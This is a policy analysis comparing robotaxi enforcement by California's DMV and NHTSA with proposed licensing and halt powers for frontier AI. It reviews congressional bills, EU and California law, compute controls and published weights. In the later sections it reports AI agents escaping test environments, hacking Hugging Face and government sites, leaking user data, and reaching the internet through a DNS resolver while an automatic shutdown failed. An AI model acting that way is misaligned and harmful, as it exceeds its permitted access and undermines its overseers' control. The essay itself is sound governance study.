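California's DMV and NHTSA were both faster when they could act without first proving their case. All the fast orders in the table came from the DMV, but two cases count against the explanation that it is just quicker than NHTSA. The DMV took about 55 months to reach a decision on Tesla's advertising, partly because it had to prove its accusation at a hearing before it could suspend the licence. NHTSA stopped EasyMile's passenger service within a week, because the shuttles needed its permission.

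The Tesla case also shows that the power to license a company isn't enough unless the regulator can suspend the licence before a dispute is resolved.

Even then, the regulator may choose to wait. The DMV could restrict permits from 28 April 2026, three weeks before the May incidents, but did not impose the freeway ban until November. A favourable burden of proof therefore makes a fast order possible, but whether officials issue one depends on something else, perhaps a video or a repeated failure.

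### Mild sanctions with a severe one behind them

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that mild sanctions work best when the regulator can also impose a severe one. They drew enforcement as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most cases should end, followed by warnings, fines and criminal penalties, with licence suspension or revocation at the top. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company won't cooperate, and comes back down if it does.

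A regulator that can impose only the most severe penalties is in a weak position, because companies can reasonably doubt that it will shut them down over a minor violation. California's DMV was roughly in that position until it gained the power to restrict permits in April 2026.

Tesla's advertising case fits the theory well, because the company changed its wording while the DMV could still suspend its licence. The Cybercab is nearly the opposite case, because NHTSA had no severe sanction it could use quickly, and Tesla went on planning its expansion.

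A recall is a fairly mild duty for a company that can update its software over the air. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars about two weeks after its suspension. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, eight days after the freeway restriction, including one for the closed-lane problem that had led to the restriction (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

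The restriction may have made Waymo more willing to call the problem a defect. If Waymo met the deadline of five working days for reporting a defect, it made both recall decisions on or after 12 November, the day after the restriction. By then its cars had been entering closed lanes for six weeks.

But three more cars had entered closed lanes on 9 November, which might have persuaded Waymo's safety staff to act even without California's restriction. Waymo had also finished the software fix for the other recall, on police directing traffic, by 6 November. The restriction can't have caused that fix, though it may have sped up the paperwork.

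Pony.ai was much slower to issue a recall. OECD's *Pony.ai Recalls Autonomous Driving Software After Crash in California* (2022) dates the recall to about 7 March 2022, 108 days after the suspension. By then the company had already repaired the three cars, which the suspension may have encouraged.

All of these recalls have another weakness as evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite's claim, which is about companies that cooperate to avoid a severe sanction. The recalls came after the regulator had already imposed one, so at most they show that a company cooperates after being sanctioned.

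Waymo's June recall is closer to the case the theory describes. California could have restricted or suspended Waymo's permits at the time but had not publicly done so. *Waymo recalls 4k robotaxis to stop them driving into construction zones* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off every freeway while a fix was still in development. Waymo then filed its report on time. The company was about as cooperative as a regulator could expect, but the remedy still failed.

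The theory predicted Waymo's cooperation well, but cooperation wasn't enough. Waymo had strong reasons to keep its cars away from road workers but could not do so reliably. Threats can make a company try harder, but they are of little use if its engineers don't know how to fix the problem. In later work, Braithwaite reserved the top of the pyramid for incompetent companies as well as stubborn ones. A severe sanction on an incompetent company is meant to stop the activity, and the freeway ban fits that description.

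### What the case record leaves out

The table has eight cases involving six companies, and five of them come from one California department. With so few cases, a single new one could change the conclusions. If Tesla withdrew the Cybercab next month after a private warning from NHTSA, the agency's questions would seem far more effective than they do now.

The cases are also a biased sample, because each became public through a crash, a video or an open dispute. Companies that complied quietly left little or no public record. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, partly because manufacturers often agreed to a recall while still discussing the problem with the agency. Looking only at the public disputes makes companies seem more stubborn, and NHTSA weaker, than they are.

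Another bias makes regulators look better. The table counts time from an event that somebody noticed. If another agency had not told the DMV about the dragging, the table might have no 22-day figure for Cruise. A company that hid a dangerous fault wouldn't appear in it.

The Inspector General found documents missing from 22 of 24 NHTSA investigation files from 2018 and 2019. In one case, NHTSA declined to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the problem. Informal discussions with manufacturers therefore sometimes fail, and with so many records missing, NHTSA may not know how often.

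Finally, there is no comparison group, so we can't know what Waymo would have done in November without California's order. In May it left the freeways one day after the incidents, apparently on its own initiative. In November, with an order, it took six days. It is very unlikely that companies respond faster without orders, but we can't rule that out from these dates. A proper test would compare similar companies with similar faults under different rules, and so far there have been too few driverless car companies to run one.

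## What a licence for frontier AI would require, and what authorities can do now

California could stop Pony.ai, Cruise and Waymo quickly because each company held a permit that the state could suspend or restrict. No American law yet requires an AI developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, so regulators have no equivalent permit to take away. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but only one would create a full licence.

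### Permission to train, permission to release, or a duty to register

People use "licensing" for three designs that make different acts unlawful.

| Design | What is unlawful | What happens if officials do nothing | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Starting a large training run without permission | The run cannot start | None of the three bills, though the SAFE AI Act draft could limit how fast capabilities grow |
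| Approval before release | Making a model available without permission | The model stays unreleased | The MONITOR Act |
| Registration with a power to block | Failing to register, or carrying on after a blocking order | The developer can release the model | The EU's AI Act |

Suppose a developer wants to start training a model on 1 February, finish on 1 June and release it on 1 July. If officials must approve the training, they have to decide in January, before there is a model to test, and can examine only the developer's security plans and its predictions from smaller models. If they must approve the release, they can test the finished model in June, but by then it may have been running on the company's own computers for weeks. Under registration, they can run the same tests in June, but the developer can release the model on 1 July if they haven't reached a decision.

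"Release" also needs a definition. A company can use a model internally long before any customer does, for instance to write code for the model's successor. A law that covers only public release would not cover this internal use.

### The three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

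| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
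| What triggers review | Developing frontier models, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Planning to release an advanced model | Planning to use a model, inside or outside the company |
| What officials can stop | A dangerous model | Any advanced model without approval | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| What a developer risks | Civil penalties, even for near misses | Having no lawful way to release the model | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended actions its models take against third parties |

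The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service, would require a full licence. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, although it would not require a licence. It would set binding safety standards and have the government do its own testing, while the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent organisations.

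The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to regulating training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If the bill became law in March 2027, the delayed measures would start in September 2028.

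Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July, when she introduced it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The July version was meant to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. It would also have let the government suspend both the development and deployment of a model.

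An earlier and much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, went further in overriding state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful overall because of how far it overrode state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act instead sets a minimum that states may exceed. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, it also adds an Office of AI Security and guarantees verifiers access inside the companies. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, perhaps because it gives up control over state laws.

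Other members of Congress have proposed narrower or harsher measures. Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would bar developers from deploying covered models unless they complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity.

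### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington would decide whether to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

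Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model would help an amateur make a weapon that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100, twice the threshold in Anthropic's draft. Under a licence, officials could refuse approval until the developer had addressed the evaluators' concern. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the risk was imminent. Without a known plot, the judge might well decide that it wasn't, and the developer could then release the model.

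The two figures come from California's frontier AI law, where they define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to describe what the government has to prove. California's DMV can also restrict a robotaxi permit over an "imminent hazard", but it doesn't have to convince a judge first.

The draft would have independent evaluators test the models and tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. As with Waymo's recalls, the deadline would run from a decision rather than from the first sign of trouble, so a slow assessment would delay the report. The AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to please the company.

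An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Requiring a judge's approval to block a model has an advantage, because officials acting alone might do so on thin evidence, or to punish a company they dislike. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. One reason to think so is that the draft would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. It would also override some state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected.

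A judge can act quickly in an emergency, and lawmakers could keep court review while changing which side has the burden of proof. For example, the government could block a model first, and the developer could then ask a court to lift the order. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions while keeping a possibly dangerous model out of use during the case.

### Powers already in force

The European Union has the most extensive powers so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, which can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) traces these powers to Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. A developer needs no prior approval but must notify the Commission when a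 model's training passes 10^25 arithmetic operations, because the law presumes such models pose a systemic risk.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission has mostly asked questions so far. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and attacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can regulate models on the European market but can't regulate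 earlier tests, even if a model does damage during them.

California's law, Senate Bill 53, has applied since January 2026. It relies on disclosure and does not let the state block a model. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, explain their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 17 and a half hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

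After the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, state legislators chose to put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

California may soon go much further. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing from training onwards and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes an emergency shutdown power, which would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*,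 2026). These are proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue legislation from January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

The federal government already conducts voluntary reviews of new frontier models under an executive order, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer that values good relations with Washington may treat such requests as orders, but the government would have to find a legal basis to compel one that doesn't.

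### Investigations and lawsuits under general law

Authorities can also use laws that apply to all businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

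On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

These actions leave the authorities in roughly the same position as NHTSA with the Cybercab. They can compel answers, which may be very valuable, but neither a subpoena nor a newly filed lawsuit takes a model out of service. The FTC would have to show that a company treated people unfairly or deceived them, and California would have to prove its allegations. A careful developer might also win such a case after a terrible accident, because liability under these laws generally depends on whether the company behaved badly, whereas a licence could depend on whether the model is safe enough to release.

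### The case for a licence

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues set out an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release.
2. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
3. Models can spread quickly, and nobody can recall every copy of one that has been published or stolen.
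4. Punishment after the harm may therefore come too late, so someone should check the most capable models beforehand.

They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to ensure compliance, with licensing as one option. They thought a licence might be warranted for the highest-risk activities if milder rules proved inadequate. They did not want to license AI in general and worried about burdening developers of less dangerous systems.

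The events of 2026 strengthened the argument that companies can't be left to check themselves. Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff says Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, with bad results, and wants independent monitors inside AI companies.

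But these events are better evidence for supervising development than for licensing release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of dangerous capabilities, and a release licence would not forbid such tests and might well require them. To prevent another break-in like it, a regulator would need rules about how companies contain models during testing. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use comes closer, though the tests would still have to be secure.

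### Capture, thresholds and weak measurement

Large companies may support a licence because it keeps smaller rivals out. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had several co-authors who worked at leading AI companies. A company with hundreds of lawyers can cope with an approval process that might put a startup out of business. Tiered duties reduce this problem, since a small developer that trains no frontier models would need no licence.

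Anthropic's draft suggests another way a company can shape the law in its own interest. It would make it hard to block a model, which helps companies that already have models to sell. Worries about capture are therefore a reason to look closely at who drafts the rules and who pays the evaluators, but they count against lenient rules as well as strict licences.

Thresholds are harder to get right. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above Europe's threshold and below California's, though equally dangerous in both places. Better training methods can also produce the same capabilities with less computing, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models over time. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers rather than models, perhaps based on how much they spend on AI research.

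Revenue is a worse measure than spending. The Great American AI Act draft covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That rule would not cover a new company that spent billions of investors' money on a frontier model before selling anything. Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by using several thresholds and letting the regulator update them.

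The difficulty of measuring AI is a more serious objection. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than any law. He concludes that governments should rely on competing verifiers instead of fixed rules. But competition does not create a better test, and verifiers may compete for developers' business partly by being lenient.

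The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that some of the evaluation methods a licence would need do not yet exist. It also pointed out that an approval requirement can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggested that, because there are about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Martino Lena sees a related problem in Europe, where the companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

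If nobody can measure the risk well, a licence may certify a dangerous model and give everyone false confidence in it. But a government that has to prove danger in court before it can block a model needs good measurements even more. Weak tests cause problems under every design, and the burden of proof determines which problems. A licence requirement may delay a safe model too long, while a power to block may let a dangerous model be released. The second mistake is much worse for models that could kill thousands of people, but a long delay would be hard to justify for a model only slightly more capable than those already on sale.

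## Does the evidence from cars carry over to frontier AI?

A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to enforce it if the developer never applies or ignores a refusal. The car cases give some reason to think that officials could do this. To carry that conclusion over to AI, one needs six premises:

1. The authority can see the licensed activity without the company's help.
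2. The authority controls something the company needs.
3. An order to stop ends the danger.
4. Acting after a first incident is soon enough.
5. The company cannot escape by moving.
6. The authority will act even when acting is costly.

If all six are true, an authority could enforce a licence against a reluctant developer.

California's regulation of robotaxis comes fairly close to satisfying every premise on the list. For frontier AI, the premise about control holds up best. Officials can observe much less of the activity than they can with robotaxis, and an order to stop achieves little once a developer has published its model.

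### Robotaxis break the rules in front of witnesses

Without needing the companies' help, a police officer in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn, a bystander filmed Uber's car running a red light, and Austin's school district counted Waymo's violations.

Officials did need help with the details. The DMV learned that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian only because another agency mentioned it. On 24 October 2023, the day the DMV suspended Cruise, Koopman (2023) gave San Francisco's county transportation authority a list of recommendations for cities, including the ability to audit companies' self-reports.

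An official can see the building where a training run takes place and perhaps estimate how much electricity it uses, but can't tell whether the chips inside are training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Officials can see even less when employees use an unreleased model to write code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks under Californian and European law, covers the models it has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally.

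A government may not notice an AI incident even when it is the victim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

Outsiders do catch some of these incidents. Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. But Transluce could find traces only because the agents had reached the internet, and outsiders can't find traces of a dangerous model that stays inside its developer's network.

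The best reply is to put officials or independent assessors inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues, 2026) argues that this allows deeper assessment of risks that depend on a developer's internal systems and practices. American bank regulators already station examiners inside the largest banks. This gives up the premise as stated, because the authority now depends on the company to let inspectors in and show them its records. But a refusal is easy to see, and a law could make it a ground for suspending the licence, just as California can suspend a robotaxi company that doesn't answer its questions.

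### A counterpart for the licence plate

Uber's service ended because its cars needed registrations. A frontier developer needs an enormous amount of computing, and a rough calculation shows how much. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. For a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, the developer needs

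10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 of these chips, the run takes 96 days.

It is hard to hide that much equipment. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the largest AI cluster in March 2025, belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, contained 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. An authority could try to cut off a developer at several points:

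| What the developer needs | Who could withhold it | How fast it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip makers, or officials who control exports | Slowly | Chips already delivered keep working |
| A data centre | The owner, the electricity supplier or a court | Within hours | Other customers may depend on the same site |
| A cloud contract | The company that rents out the computing | Within hours | Some developers own their data centres |
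| Paying customers | A regulator that bans sales | Within days | The developer can still use the model internally |

The cloud contract is the closest match to a vehicle registration. A cloud company has other customers and does other business with the government, so it has little reason to risk penalties for one client. It can also stop the work without the developer's consent. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) supports wider "Know Your Customer" measures, in which a seller checks who is buying and for what. Microsoft, a large cloud provider, also wants mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models. A regulator that knows which customers rent tens of thousands of chips can ask those customers about a licence.

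Blocking sales would put less pressure on an AI developer than on a robotaxi company. A robotaxi company that can't carry passengers has nothing to sell, but an AI developer barred from selling a model could still use it to build the next one, and investors might be willing to fund that.

There is a serious legal gap, though. The DMV could act against Uber through its car registrations because the law already required them, whereas no American law generally requires a licence to run a large computing cluster. Data centres do need permits for things like backup generators, but an official who cancelled one to stop an unsafe model would probably spend months in court over whether a permit meant to control diesel fumes could be used that way. Legislators would have to create a suitable power, for instance by forbidding cloud companies to run unlicensed models. California did something similar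 in 2018, when it let police impound self-driving cars without a permit.

Control over computing also weakens with time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years, few enough to fit in an ordinary commercial building. Legal thresholds based on training would also miss more of the risk if developers get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, because the amount of computing used in training would then be a poorer guide to what the model can do (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*).

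An authority that can cut off large computing clusters can reach the firm that trains the world's most capable model, because that firm will nearly always be using a great deal of computing. The authority may have no way to reach a company that builds an equally capable model three years later with less computing.

### OpenAI stops its own training

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model was working on an information-search task in which it was supposed to have no internet access. It did have access to a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

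OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. According to TechSpot, the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It was the company's second pause in less than three months. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it had halted reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the improvements the company made during that time, including stronger barriers between the models and the internet. The model in the September incident found a gap in those barriers.

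The second pause was OpenAI's own decision. The company said it would resume after confirming the repair and testing the system against further attacks, and it judged for itself when it had done so. Waymo could likewise decide for itself when to resume freeway rides in the states where it had stopped them voluntarily. OpenAI went further than Waymo in one respect, because it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

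OpenAI described its changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out. The company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if the system goes down, which is a sensible precaution because an earlier shutdown failed.

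No regulator has stopped a robotaxi fleet in 35 seconds, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene. Under procedures it announced in August, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. A dangerous job could run for an hour before the 35 seconds began. Nearly all of the delay in the robotaxi permit cases also came before the order.

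The pause is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop, but very weak evidence that an authority could force it to. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it monitors. A reluctant developer would have an obvious reason to skip both the standards and the monitoring.

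Another company may also disagree that a pause is necessary, and if each developer decides for itself when to stop, the most overconfident one will stop last. In August Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

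### A parked car and a copied file

A robotaxi can't hit anyone while it is parked. When Waymo took its cars off the freeways, they stopped endangering road workers that day, even though nobody had repaired the software.

A halt order can work just as well on a model that exists only on its developer's computers, because stopping the servers stops the model. But the effects of what the model has already done remain. For example, a halt order can't retrieve the private images from ChatGPT users that, according to Kahn, some of OpenAI's escaped agents leaked to the internet.

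Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can suspend its licence, close its offices and arrest its managers without affecting the copies other people have made. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive and can be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. NHTSA faced a small version of this problem with comma.ai's driving software, openpilot, but each user still needed a car. The same problem arises if someone steals unpublished weights.

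People who want to control published models can answer that weights are useless without chips to run them. Ord argues that published weights matter less if a model needs a lot of computing for each difficult task, because few people could then afford to get the best out of it. Cloud companies could also refuse to run a banned model. That would be a serious obstacle for a criminal who wanted to run 100,000 copies at once, but not for someone who needed one copy for a weekend to plan an attack.

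The premise is therefore false for published weights, and a better enforcement agency would not change that. A licensing law can avoid the problem only by requiring permission before weights are published.

### Waiting for the first incident

California restricted Waymo's freeway driving before one of its cars had hurt a road worker. The state could reasonably rely on learning from incidents because most of them were small. Even a badly faulty robotaxi usually endangers only the people near it, and a fleet makes many illegal turns and blocks many fire engines before it kills someone.

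Even driverless car companies don't learn well from each other's crashes. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise crash. The barrier hooked onto the car, which tried to pull over anyway and scraped five parked vehicles. Like the Cruise car, it kept moving after a collision when it should have stayed put. Bauranov criticizes the United States for treating each company's failures as a matter for that company alone. In aviation, investigators from different countries share their findings, and one crash can change training and equipment at hundreds of airlines.

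Frontier AI has already had many incidents. California's attorney general counts at least 80 cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, according to a summary published by EconoTimes. The incidents apparently killed nobody and gave authorities a lot of warning. But the authorities did not stop the company's work even after dozens of escapes, and California sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack.

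The next type of failure also may not start small. A robotaxi fault that kills one person before the DMV acts is terrible but limited, whereas a model that helps someone release a dangerous pathogen could kill thousands of people the first time. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. An authority that acts only after a model is released may therefore be too late.

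Supporters of licensing reasonably answer that regulators can enforce a licence requirement before anyone is harmed. California acted against Uber for lacking a permit before any of the company's San Francisco cars had injured anyone. The authority does need to catch the unlicensed activity soon enough, which is much easier if the activity is a product launch.

This condition is harder to meet for training. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. A company with 200,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over 14 days. An authority that licensed training would have to know about a large run before it began, which is another reason to get the information from cloud companies and data centre owners.

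### Leaving the state, or the country

Uber could move its testing to Arizona, but it had to drive in San Francisco to sell rides there. An AI developer can sell to people in San Francisco from almost anywhere. But a 300-megawatt data centre, unlike a car, can't be moved by truck. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States held about 75% of the computing performance in their worldwide dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A developer could move from California to Texas without changing where its models run, but to escape American federal law, it would have to find a comparable amount of hardware elsewhere.

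Export controls could make that difficult, though smugglers get around them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been as fast as the H100 and in one place, they could have completed a 10^26-operation training run in three weeks. But they were probably scattered among many buyers, which makes a single large run much harder.

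Smuggled chips mostly help companies that are already outside American jurisdiction. A California developer that wanted to avoid licensing would have to move its researchers, give up American cloud contracts and persuade its investors to accept the legal risk. Some companies might do this if the alternative was closure, but it would make little sense for one that merely disliked the approval process, especially if approval took two months and most of its customers were American.

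A competitor that has always been based abroad is a harder case than a company that moves there. American officials could ban its service and put pressure on its business partners, but they could not inspect its training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that countries need common standards so that they can compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Without an agreement on such standards, a licence can bind only the developers within its territory, who could fairly complain that their foreign competitors are not bound by it.

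### Would officials use the power?

The DMV acted against a popular company when it barred Waymo from California's freeways. But Waymo kept most of its business, and its passengers could still get home. Halting a leading AI developer would affect many more people, including those who use its models at work, and critics would tell officials that they were handing the lead to China.

President Trump made that argument in September. After agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports both the remark and OpenAI's pause in training. In Britain, the AI Security Institute says that it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers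 and wants to help the industry establish good practice.

The AI companies have made it politically easier for governments to act. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally and would do so again, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that people can keep them under control. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It did not specify that a government should impose this requirement.

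A legal requirement could even suit the companies, because obeying the same law doesn't invite an antitrust lawsuit the way an agreement among competitors to hold back a product does. TechSpot reports that Altman helped trigger such a lawsuit by supporting a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow development.

A licence helps here because the model stays unreleased if a frightened official does nothing. The developer has to push for approval, which developers are good at. A president who wants faster progress could also tell the agency to approve everything, but someone would at least have to sign the approval.

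This premise is the least certain of the six, and it could change in a week. A serious accident might make officials far more willing to act, and an election might make them either more or less willing.

### Reasons to expect an easier job

In some ways frontier AI should be easier to supervise than driverless cars. There are only about five frontier developers, while 26 companies hold California permits to test with a driver. Waymo's cars are spread across several states, and a fault can show up at any badly marked road closure. An AI developer, by contrast, runs its largest computing jobs at a limited number of fixed sites.

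The developer's own controls could help too. OpenAI says that its monitors track all activity by its frontier research models and that Control Room connects every research workload that runs a model. An inspector with access to those records would know more about what a model had been doing than the DMV knew about Cruise. The inspector could also ask, without notice on a working day, to see the 35-second halt demonstrated.

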